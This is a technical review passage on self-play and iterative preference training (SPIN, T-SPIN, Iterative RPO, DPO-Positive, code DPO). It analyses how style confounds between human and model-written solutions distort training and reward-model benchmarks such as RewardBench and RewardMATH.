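Layout changes the score by 6.8 nats here and correctness by 3.9, so an incorrect solution in the dataset's layout outscores a correct one in the model's layout. A real dataset has many stylistic cues, and their effects add up. If both answers came from the model, the layout would be equally common among chosen and rejected answers, and its effect would cancel.

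In mathematics, length is the most obvious cue that separates human solutions from machine-written ones. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that human solutions to a set of MATH problems averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written ones averaged 407. One of these problems asks for the smallest positive $k$ that makes $240k$ a perfect cube. The human solution factors $240=2^4\cdot3\cdot5$ and concludes that $k$ must be at least $2^2\cdot3^2\cdot5^2=900$. A version of GPT-4 took eight numbered steps, dropped a factor of 2 in the second and arrived at 225. Anyone who knew the two styles could identify the human solution without checking either calculation.

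Skipped steps, notation and the format of the final answer are also cues. Some appear in the opening words, before any arithmetic. These cues also tend to occur in the gold solution's unlikely tokens, which receive the largest gradient updates.

A model that took this shortcut would write shorter solutions in the dataset's notation and leave out intermediate steps, without solving more new problems. It might solve fewer if it needed those steps. The loss and the margin would look normal throughout training, so catching the drift would require tracking solution length and step count alongside accuracy on problems outside the training set.

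SPIN's own outputs show some drift of this kind. Chen and colleagues report that answers from later iterations typically become more concise and more like the dataset's. One example asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The dataset's answer says it has no access to current data and points the reader to official statistics. By iteration 2 the model opened with the same disclaimer but then cited a consultancy report and gave growth forecasts to a tenth of a percentage point. In another example, about commuting in Southampton, the suspiciously exact percentages in the starting model's answer disappeared after training. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, also rose by 11 points, so the changes went beyond phrasing.

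### Correct answers on the rejected side

SPIN doesn't check whether the rejected answer is wrong. The final model reached 39% accuracy on GSM8K, and at that rate about two in five rejected solutions to such problems would be correct. When both solutions in a pair are correct, the pair contains no information about correctness, so training can lower its loss only by learning the difference in style or completeness. The problem grows as the model improves, and a model with 90% accuracy would be penalized for a correct solution in nine out of ten pairs.

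In theory, once the model's distribution matches the dataset's, any given text is as likely to be chosen as rejected, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out. But a correct solution in the model's own words may never appear among the dataset's answers. In that case, the updates cancel out only after the model has stopped writing that way.

Discarding every pair whose rejected answer passes an answer check would remove the penalty on the model's correct answers. But in every remaining pair, the correct answer would come from the dataset and the incorrect one from the model, so the model could still learn to prefer the dataset's style instead of correctness. Preventing this requires pairs whose two answers share a style, such as one model sample that passes the check and one that fails it.

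### Instability and two remedies

SPIN was less steady in later experiments than the first results suggest. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that the published algorithm draws rejected answers from the latest model alone, while the released code mixes samples from the two latest. They compared the two methods using the small model gemma-2b and UltraChat200k. GSM8K accuracy rose from 19.3% to 21.2% over three iterations with two past models, but stayed at about 18% with one.

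Part of that difference may be chance. In the first iteration only the base model exists, so the two versions are identical, yet their scores already differed by 1.1 points.

Both versions also penalized the policy for moving away from the base model by replacing the reference model with a blend proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{1-\alpha}$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model and $\alpha=0.95$. Below $\alpha=0.8$ the policy stayed so close to the base model that its scores hardly improved. On a chat benchmark, the penalty seemed to help with questions about the humanities and science but made little difference in mathematics. Alami and colleagues also tried drawing rejected answers equally from all past models, which led to a clearer improvement in writing than in reasoning.

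*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reran SPIN for five iterations on the original starting model, again with 50,000 UltraChat200k answers, and compared it with its own method, T-SPIN. The starting model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, 1.8% on MATH and an average of 38.6% over ten benchmarks.

| Iteration | GSM8K, SPIN | GSM8K, T-SPIN | MATH, SPIN | MATH, T-SPIN | Average, SPIN | Average, T-SPIN |
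|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 36.2% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 39.8% |
| 1 | 32.5% | 40.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 39.8% | 42.6% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 40.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 41.1% | 42.8% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 40.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 40.9% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 40.7% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 40.6% | 43.5% |

SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then slipped, while T-SPIN's kept rising. Both methods score too low on MATH for those results to be very informative.

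Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's instability to its stopping point, where the model's answer is identical to the dataset's. They argue that the loss is then the same constant for every policy, so any policy is optimal. This is true for a pair of identical texts, but such a pair also has zero gradient, so it doesn't change the model. If the two answers are different texts from the same distribution, the current policy is still the best one on average. Instability near that point more plausibly comes from fitting chance differences in a finite set of pairs.

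They support their second criticism with direct evidence. In nearly half of the samples they examined at iteration 1, a higher reward (the gain over the reference model, times $\lambda$) went with a lower log-likelihood. This is the same pattern as in the gold pair whose loss fell while the incorrect answer stayed more probable, and it appeared even though the model had already been trained on the chosen answers with SFT.

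T-SPIN changes the loss in two ways. It removes the reference model, and it adds a third answer $y_0$, which the initial model wrote before the first iteration. With the default settings, and leaving out the prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)+0.1\,\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y')-\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\big].$$

The second term favours the latest model's answer over the initial model's, which gives training a direction even when $y$ and $y'$ have become hard to tell apart. This term doesn't check correctness either, so it favours the latest model's answer even when that answer is wrong and the initial model's is correct.

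Without the second term, T-SPIN's GSM8K accuracy fell from 36.2% to 29.9% and then rose to 39.0% in the first three iterations. Its final average was 41.8%, compared with 40.6% for SPIN and 43.5% for full T-SPIN, so both changes seem to contribute. More than half of full T-SPIN's total gain in the average came from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Its score there rose from 2.8% to 31.1%.

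Because T-SPIN has no reference model, a pair whose gold solution starts at a log-likelihood of −300 and whose incorrect sample starts at −60 has an initial loss of 240, compared with 0.69 under DPO. The pair keeps almost its full weight until the gold solution is nearly as likely as the incorrect sample. A low loss then means that the model ranks the gold solution above the incorrect sample, but training also pushes the model much harder toward the human author's style. Wang and colleagues tested T-SPIN only on UltraChat's machine-written answers, where that push does little harm.

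Plain SFT did better in the experiments with T-SPIN than in the original SPIN experiments. Two epochs on all 200,000 answers brought GSM8K accuracy to 42.3%, higher than any iteration of SPIN or T-SPIN, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that another epoch of SFT lowered it slightly. On the same 50,000 answers that SPIN used, SFT reached an average of 40.7%, almost exactly SPIN's final score. These results cast doubt on SPIN's advantage over SFT, though T-SPIN still beat SFT by about two points with the same amount of data.

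### The same confound in tests of reward models

A reward model scores answers, and reinforcement learning can use those scores as its training signal. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, measures how often they score the correct answer in a pair above the incorrect one. In its mathematics subset, people wrote all the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 wrote all the incorrect ones, so a reward model can pass by distinguishing human writing from GPT-4's.

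*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) criticized this design and introduced an alternative, RewardMATH. GPT-4 rewrites the human solution step by step, and the reward model has to score the rewrite above nine incorrect solutions from various models. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) repeats the earlier paper's warning that correct solutions in RewardBench consistently have fewer steps, which reward models could exploit.

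*AceMath* (2024) reports accuracies above 95% on RewardBench but around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Part of the drop comes from the format, since guessing succeeds half the time against RewardBench's one incorrect solution and a tenth of the time against RewardMATH's nine. The changes in ranking are more informative. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Oasst-rm-2.1 ranked near the top of RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it fell below Beaver-7b, which had been at the bottom of RewardBench. Internlm2-7b ranked first on RewardMATH.

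RewardMATH changed several things at once. In 2025, Kim and colleagues, from the same group, separated these changes by scoring 14 reward models on pairs that varied the chosen and rejected solutions independently. The rewrites are GPT-4o's versions of the same human solutions. Guessing scores 50% in every column.

| Reward model | Human vs GPT-4 error | Rewrite vs GPT-4 error | Human vs error from a random model | Rewrite vs error from a random model |
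|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst-rm-2.1 | 95.1% | 20.2% | 79.5% | 50.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 87.8% | 73.4% | 67.5% |
| Internlm2-7b | 94.9% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 75.1% |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 89.3% | 98.6% | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 14.8% | 38.8% | 32.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

Rewriting the chosen solution while leaving the incorrect one unchanged lowered Oasst-rm-2.1's accuracy from 95% to 20%. ReasonEval-7B had the opposite bias and scored GPT-4's incorrect solution above the human one 85% of the time, which is an accuracy of 15%. Weak mathematical ability alone can't explain a result so far below 50%, because a model that couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and had no other bias would be right about half the time.

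Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose from 11th among the 14 reward models in the first column to first in the last, while ArmoRM fell from first to seventh. The last column also predicted usefulness better. When each reward model selected the best of 64 solutions by a separate model, Oasst-rm-2.1 gave the lowest accuracy, 26%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B the second highest, 53%.

Rewriting only the chosen side was not enough, because the rewrites still differed in length from GPT-4's errors. Kim and colleagues measured how well each design predicts overoptimization, the tendency of a reward model's scores to diverge from true accuracy as selection for high scores gets stronger. In their main experiment, the original RewardBench design explained 3% of the variance between reward models. Rewriting the human solutions raised this to 18%, drawing errors from random models raised it to 25%, and doing both raised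 it to 82%.

*RM-Bench* (2024) matches length more closely. In its plain style, correct mathematics solutions average 319 tokens and incorrect ones average 321. But all its solutions come from one model, GPT-4o, and Kim and colleagues found that this design predicted overoptimization less well than a design with errors from many models.

The results of preference training on gold solutions can be misread in the same way. DPO and SPIN train an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much its log-probability has risen relative to the reference model. If the trained policy scores held-out gold solutions above its own mistakes 95% of the time, that may mean no more than Oasst-rm-2.1's 95% did. A better test uses held-out pairs in which one model wrote both the correct and the incorrect solution.

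## Iterative reasoning preference optimization: human solutions for problems the model never solves

When the model writes both answers in a pair, authorship no longer distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, but problems the model never solves yield no pairs. Pang and colleagues take most of their chosen answers from the model and use the human solution for these unsolved problems. Their method, iterative reasoning preference optimization (Iterative RPO), also adds an NLL term to the DPO loss. Later papers disagree about whether that term helps.

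### The procedure

The starting model was Llama-2-70B-chat, a 70-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2023. On GSM8K, each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and sorts the solutions into a correct set and an incorrect set.
3. The gold solution joins the correct set, so that this set is never empty.
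4. The program forms ten pairs per problem by stepping through the two sets in parallel. When it reaches the end of a set, it starts again from the first element.
5. The model trains on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs with the DPO loss plus the NLL term. The reference model is a frozen copy from the start of the round.

Pang and colleagues ran four rounds of training. In the last two, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 to make the samples more varied, so that the improved model would still produce enough mistakes. They excluded problems with no incorrect samples.

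Because of the restart rule in step 4, the gold solution appears more often the harder the problem is for the model:

| Correct samples out of 30 | Size of the correct set with the gold solution | Pairs with the gold solution, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 17 | 18 | 0 or 1 |

If a problem stays unsolved in all four rounds, the same human solution is therefore used as the chosen answer 40 times, paired with different wrong answers. Such problems are probably rare on GSM8K, where even Hwang and colleagues' smaller models left only 1% to 7% unsolved. If the share here was 3%, about 225 problems would have contributed 2,250 gold pairs per round, or 4% of the training set.

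### Results on Llama-2-70B-chat

Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH, with 20 samples and 15 pairs per problem, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. ARC has no gold solutions, so they left out of training any question for which the model generated no correct sample.

| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
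| SFT on gold solutions | 63.5% | – | – |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO alone, one round | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the NLL term, round 1 | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 20.8% | 86.7% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

The absolute scores are now outdated. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, with about a seventeenth of the parameters, solves 75.5% of GSM8K before any of this training. The differences between rows are still informative. On GSM8K, adding the NLL term to a single round of DPO on the same pairs raised the score by 11 points. On MATH, DPO alone did not improve the score.

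Adding a second round improved accuracy more than adding pairs to the first. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with fresh samples raised it to 78.0%.

### What the gold solutions contributed

All of these runs included the gold solutions, so how much the solutions contributed is unknown. The 11-point gap between the runs with and without the NLL term measures only the effect of that term, because both used the same pairs.

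The ARC results show that the method can work without human solutions, but there were few ARC problems that the model never solved. A model guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in 30 attempts 99.98% of the time, though a model that is confidently wrong can still miss every time. On a typical GSM8K problem, where the answer is a number, a random guess is rarely right.

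SFT on the chosen set scored 1.7 points higher than SFT on gold solutions, but the two rows don't cleanly compare model-written solutions with human ones. The chosen set held up to ten solutions per problem, while the gold set had one. The amount of data alone could explain the difference, since accuracy rose by another 1.7 points, to 66.9%, when Pang and colleagues doubled the chosen set. The chosen set also contained some gold solutions. With GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

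"Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization" also tracked the log-likelihoods of the correct and incorrect answers from the first round's pairs during both SFT runs. SFT on the chosen answers raised both almost equally. SFT on the gold solutions barely raised the log-likelihood of the correct answers, although the gap between correct and incorrect ones widened slightly. Accuracy still rose by eight points. This suggests that the model improved mostly by learning to write a different kind of solution, rather than by favouring the correct solutions it could already write.

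*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence on the value of adding pairs for problems the model never solves. They trained models to solve problems over several turns by writing Python code and reading its output. They built all their pairs from model samples and left out prompts without a correct sample. They trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B for three rounds and varied the number of samples per prompt.

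| Samples per prompt | Prompts covered in round 1 | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
| 12 | 83% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 92.5% | 83.9% | 51.2% |

Increasing the samples from 12 to 30 added another tenth of the prompts, mostly hard ones, and accuracy barely changed. Adding human solutions for the remaining 7.5% might also barely change the average score. But these test sets have the same mix of difficulty as the training problems, and a test of only hard problems could give a different result.

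Human solutions may also help more than extra samples would. Xiong and colleagues found that preference training raised pass@k only for small k. Beyond about 16 samples, the trained and untrained models solved similar shares of the problems. They conclude that training on a model's own samples brings out knowledge it already has without adding any. According to *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024), a problem that yields no pair in one round is also likely to stay unsolved in the next. The paper addresses this by introducing new problems in each round, which requires no human solutions.

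### What the NLL term does to a gold solution

For a chosen answer with $|y_w|$ tokens, the loss in Iterative RPO is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

Pang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. Training now pushes the chosen answer's log-likelihood up with weight $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha/|y_w|$, where $m$ is the margin, and still pushes the rejected answer's down with weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$.

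Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking DPO* that at the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the NLL term pushes on the chosen answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does. That is true if the NLL term sums over tokens, but Pang and colleagues divide it by the answer's length. For a gold solution of 160 tokens, the NLL term's weight is then about 0.006, while DPO's starts at 0.05, eight times as large. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows. The two weights are equal at a margin of about 2.7, and at 3.5 the NLL term's weight is twice DPO's.

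Late in training, then, a pair with a gold solution amounts mainly to SFT on human text. Dividing by length strengthens this effect, because each token of a 160-token human solution gets twice the weight of a token in a 320-token self-sample. The NLL term also starts higher for a gold solution (1.43) than for a self-sample (0.36), based on the averages that Yan and colleagues measured on MATH, so training can lower the total loss further by imitating the human solution.

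The NLL term was meant for chosen answers that the model sampled itself. In the GSM8K runs, these answers lost probability without the term, through likelihood displacement, and gained probability with it. A gold solution needs this protection less, because it resembles the rejected answer less than a self-sample does. Pang and colleagues limit the finding to training data that comes mostly from the previous round's model, where both answers are reasonably probable. Of their own data, the gold solutions to unsolved problems fit this description least well. For text from other sources, such as other models, Pang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the term is necessary.

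### The dispute over the NLL term

Xiong and colleagues found that adding the term to their multi-turn training lowered accuracy. It helped only when they started from a model that had received just 100 steps of SFT.

| Starting model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three epochs of SFT | Three rounds of DPO | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Three epochs of SFT | The same with the NLL term | 81.7% | 49.5% |
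| 100 steps of SFT | One round of DPO | 57.8% | 27.9% |
| 100 steps of SFT | The same with the NLL term | 61.0% | 30.1% |

Chance could account for much of any one of these differences, but the two benchmarks moved in the same direction both times. In the third round, the chosen (correct) answers had an average log-likelihood of −126 with the NLL term and −166 without it, while the rejected (incorrect) answers had −222 and −350. The chosen answers were therefore 40 nats higher with the term and the rejected ones 128 nats higher, which made the gap between them about half as wide. Xiong and colleagues think the term makes the model's samples less diverse, which hurts the later rounds.

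They attribute the conflict with Pang and colleagues to the starting model, since Llama-2-70B-chat had received no SFT on the task. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pang and colleagues also started from a model that had received SFT on the chosen answers, and there the term made an even larger difference (73.1% against 60.3%).

Training intensity is another possible explanation. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps per round on batches of 16 pairs, at a learning rate of $7\times10^{-7}$. Xiong and colleagues used $4\times10^{-7}$ and usually got their best model after 150 to 600 steps on batches of 32. When they tried $10^{-6}$, the model's reasoning collapsed within a few steps. If gentler training keeps the chosen answers from losing much probability, the NLL term has little loss to correct and only trains the model to imitate those answers.

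Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, agree with Pang and colleagues about the NLL term, which they report is critical for accuracy and prevents training from collapsing. They used the higher learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and trained on whole groups of correct and incorrect answers instead of single pairs. In their mathematics experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base samples the answers during training and a program sorts them by final answer. Their loss divides the DPO part by length and uses $\beta=5$, so the NLL term's gradient on a chosen answer starts at 40% of the DPO part's, compared with about an eighth for a 160-token solution in Iterative RPO.

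All of this evidence comes wholly or mainly from chosen answers that a model sampled from itself. For pairs from outside the model, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared three options on a vision-language model: plain DPO, a loss with an added SFT term, and SFT on the chosen answers followed by DPO. Running SFT first was the most stable option and gave the lowest final loss and the highest reward accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin). Rafailov and colleagues recommend this step, but it did not improve Pang and colleagues' results on GSM8K. However, the SFT term in the comparison had a coefficient of only 0.001, and a low loss or a high reward accuracy can reflect a learned style rather than better answers.

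### DPO-Positive

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed a narrower remedy in *Smaug* (2024). Their loss, DPO-Positive, penalizes the policy only when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. In terms of the gain $g_\theta(y)$ from the DPO loss, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\,]-\lambda\beta\max\big(0,\,-g_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big).$$

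If the chosen answer's log-likelihood falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 25, the DPO margin with $\beta=0.1$ is 2 and the loss is 0.13. DPO-Positive with $\lambda=5$ subtracts 2.5 from that margin, which raises the loss to 0.97. If the chosen answer's log-likelihood instead rises by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 15, the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.13. While the penalty is active, the gradient on the chosen answer's log-likelihood is $1+\lambda$ times as large as the gradient on the rejected answer's, or six times in this example.

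This term has much less effect on a gold solution than the NLL term. If a human solution's log-likelihood starts at −300 and rises to −270, the penalty never applies and the pair trains exactly as under DPO, with no extra push to imitate the human wording. But the penalty only discourages the log-likelihood from falling below its starting level, which for a gold solution is so low that the model would practically never write the text anyway.

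Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive still allows DPO's shortcut, in which the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero. In a small network with four prompts and four responses each, DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability from falling but hardly raised it for some prompts, and responses outside the pairs gained probability. DPO with the NLL term avoided these problems. DPO-Positive did better when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small set of chat pairs for 100 epochs. It kept the policy close to the reference model, while the NLL term pushed the chosen answers' probabilities toward 1 and moved the policy far from the reference.

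Neither remedy consistently gives the best results on mathematics. Cho and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on reasoning data and measured GSM8K accuracy of 27.5% with DPO, 29.0% with DPO-Positive and 26.9% with DPO plus the NLL term. These are single runs, and the differences are close to what chance would produce. *Future Policy Approximation* compared the same three losses on larger models, using solutions each model had sampled for the MATH training problems. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

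| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with the NLL term | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8% | 47.9% | 45.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6% | 29.7% | 29.5% | 25.0% |

The NLL term lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's score by more than two points and made almost no difference to the other two models. DPO-Positive gave the best result of the three methods on one model and the worst on the others. Pang and colleagues' 11-point gain from the NLL term therefore looks specific to their model and training settings.

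### Iterative DPO without human solutions

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used neither the gold solutions nor the NLL term. They sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, paired correct with incorrect ones by final answer, and trained with the plain DPO loss. After six rounds, the average over five benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Reinforcement learning methods that started from the same model and used 8,000 MATH problems reached 46.9% to 48.7%. The 16-point gain is well beyond chance, but the ranking among these methods means little because two of the five benchmarks have 40 problems or fewer.

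Like Pang and colleagues, they raised the sampling temperature in later rounds, from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.2. With the temperature held at 0.7, the sixth round reached 46.2%, two points lower than with the increases. More varied samples can provide some of the pairs that a fixed temperature would miss, without any outside text.

The approach depends on a capable starting model. In a separate test with one round of DPO and eight samples per problem, pairs labelled by final answer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks from 56.7% to 63.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4% to 25.7%. SFT on solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-V3 brought Qwen2.5-7B to about the same level, 62.5%.

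Within eight attempts, Qwen2.5-7B solved 88% of MATH-500, a sample of MATH's test problems, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 48%. At that rate, about half of Llama's training problems would have produced no correct sample, so human solutions could have supplied far more of the missing pairs than they could for Pang and colleagues on GSM8K. But Llama also gained almost nothing from the thousands of problems it could solve, so missing pairs were probably not its only difficulty.

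## Competitive programming: dataset solutions as the chosen code

On GSM8K, the model generated most of the data, and human solutions filled a few gaps. In competitive programming, human solutions can make up most of the data, because the problems are hard and the datasets hold many human submissions, including failed ones. Xu and colleagues ran two experiments on such problems in 2024, using Meta's 2023 Code Llama models. Theirs is also the three-answer example showing that DPO's loss can favour answers outside its data. The scores are now of historical interest, but one of the runs is a rare case of DPO destroying a model's ability outright.

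### Human programs on both sides of the pair

CodeContests is a dataset of competition problems with test cases and both correct and incorrect submissions. Xu and colleagues took both the chosen and the rejected program in each pair from the dataset, so the model had written neither. After one epoch of DPO, the model produced many meaningless code snippets and solved none of the test problems.

| Training | Test problems solved (10@1k) |
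|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO, rewarded by test results | 22.4% |

Under the 10@1k metric, a model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, a filter selects ten to submit, and the problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes the hidden tests. The DPO model wrote 165,000 programs for the 165 test problems and solved none of the problems. The SFT model solved 25, so chance can't explain the difference.

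Iterative DPO, which samples new programs from the current model in each round, avoided total failure, but the resulting model solved only about a fifth as many problems as the SFT model. Fresh samples therefore did not make DPO reliable here, although few of the correct programs may have come from these samples.

### Dataset programs where every sample fails

The second experiment used APPS, a dataset of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the model and sorted them by test results. When none passed, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen program and one of the model's own programs as the rejected one.

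Such gaps would be much more common here than on GSM8K. After SFT, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of APPS's introductory test problems within five attempts. If it solved the training problems at the same rate, about three in five introductory problems and a larger share of the harder ones would need a dataset solution, so most of the chosen programs would be human-written.

Iterative DPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%. That is a real loss, but a small one next to the collapse on CodeContests. A separate test with the 13-billion-parameter model varied the starting point:

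| Starting model (13 billion parameters) | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| After SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

Without SFT, DPO failed almost completely on APPS too. PPO lost little from the same starting point, so the pretrained model could learn the task. Mismatch is one explanation, since a model without SFT gives the dataset's programs a lower probability. It would also pass fewer tests, so pairs built from its own samples would include more human programs. But SFT also teaches a model to answer in the required format, and DPO cannot directly teach that from pairs.

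### Whether the chosen programs were improbable

The mismatch explanation for CodeContests depends on whether the model had already been trained on the same correct programs during SFT. If it had, those programs would no longer have been very improbable when DPO began, so improbable chosen code is unlikely to be the main cause of the collapse. Xu and colleagues describe the SFT model as closer to the preference dataset but do not explicitly say what it was trained on. The usual practice is to run SFT on the dataset's correct solutions.

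They tested the effect of prior SFT more directly on SafeRLHF, a dataset of response pairs labeled for helpfulness and safety. After DPO, a model without SFT on this data gave safe responses 55.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for a model that first went through SFT on the preference data. This supports Rafailov and colleagues' advice to run SFT first. However, SFT on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so a smaller mismatch may account for only part of the 16-point gain. The result is also weak evidence about programs, where one wrong character can make a correct answer wrong.

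The chosen program can lose probability during DPO even after SFT. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, tracked this in three code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on 2,500 pairs from tasks built on APPS and measured the log-probabilities of 500 of those pairs every 100 updates. SFT raised the chosen program's probability. DPO lowered the probability of every kind of response they tracked, and the chosen program's fell even when DPO followed SFT. The lost probability moved to the model's most likely output, as in the squeezing effect.

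Yin and colleagues argue from this that SFT is enough when tests can verify correctness, and that DPO may do harm. Their argument depends on the model's most likely output being wrong. If that output already passes the tests, concentrating probability on it raises accuracy, even if the chosen program becomes less likely. The most likely output is usually wrong on contest problems that the model rarely solves, so the warning applies better to CodeContests than to easy benchmarks.

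### Improbable rejected programs

The incorrect programs in CodeContests also came from outside the model. SFT on correct submissions would have made them somewhat more probable, because failed submissions look much like successful ones, but the model would still have been unlikely to write any particular one. Squeezing occurs when training lowers the probability of text that is already improbable. In the APPS experiment, the model wrote the rejected programs itself, and DPO did far less damage to the SFT model. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that the source of the rejected programs explains the difference in damage.

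*PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner test. Its method trains code models on their own samples. GPT-4 writes test cases for each programming task, the model being trained writes 20 or more programs, and those that pass every test become the chosen ones. One experiment kept these chosen programs but replaced the rejected ones with altered copies of them. A script made the copies by swapping arguments, changing operators or shifting loop bounds by one. Average accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems, and their stricter versions then fell below the starting level for all four models, by 0.3 to 4.9 points. When the rejected programs were the models' own failures, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4.8 points.

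So unnatural rejected code can do harm even when the chosen code is on-policy, though its improbability is only one possible reason. A mutated copy is also nearly identical to the chosen program, which is the condition for likelihood displacement. Some of the "incorrect" programs may have been correct, because the script checked only that the mutated code was syntactically valid. The loss was also Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which, unlike DPO, uses individual answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

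### Training strength and the form of the loss

Xu and colleagues trained with $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and stopped after one epoch because performance got worse with more training. This suggests even one epoch may have been too much on CodeContests. The same learning rate also ruined Xiong and colleagues' mathematics model, which trained only on model-written pairs.

Yet Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, trained much harder without a collapse. They used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Their title calls the code "self generated", but the programs on both sides of each pair came from DeepSeekCoder-v2, not from the models they trained. The small model DeepSeekCoder-1.3B still improved on HumanEval:

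| Training of DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5% |
| SFT on the chosen programs | 39.0% |
| KTO | 40.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 42.1% |
| The same loss, with randomly selected pairs | 21.3% |

The added SFT term, which works like Pang and colleagues' NLL term, may be the important difference from Xu and colleagues' runs. Most of the improvement came from imitation, since SFT alone gained 7.5 points and the contrast with rejected programs added three more, or five of HumanEval's 164 problems. The term does not protect against bad labels, since training on random pairs left the model ten points worse than before training. The result also does not carry over fully to human code, because another language model's programs are probably closer than a contestant's to what the trained model would write.

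Yin and colleagues make the strength of the SFT term depend on how probable the chosen program is. Their loss, adaptive preference optimization (APO), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the program's token probabilities. At the averages that Yan and colleagues measured on MATH, SFT would get 76% of the weight for a human solution ($\alpha=0.24$) and 30% for a self-sample ($\alpha=0.70$).

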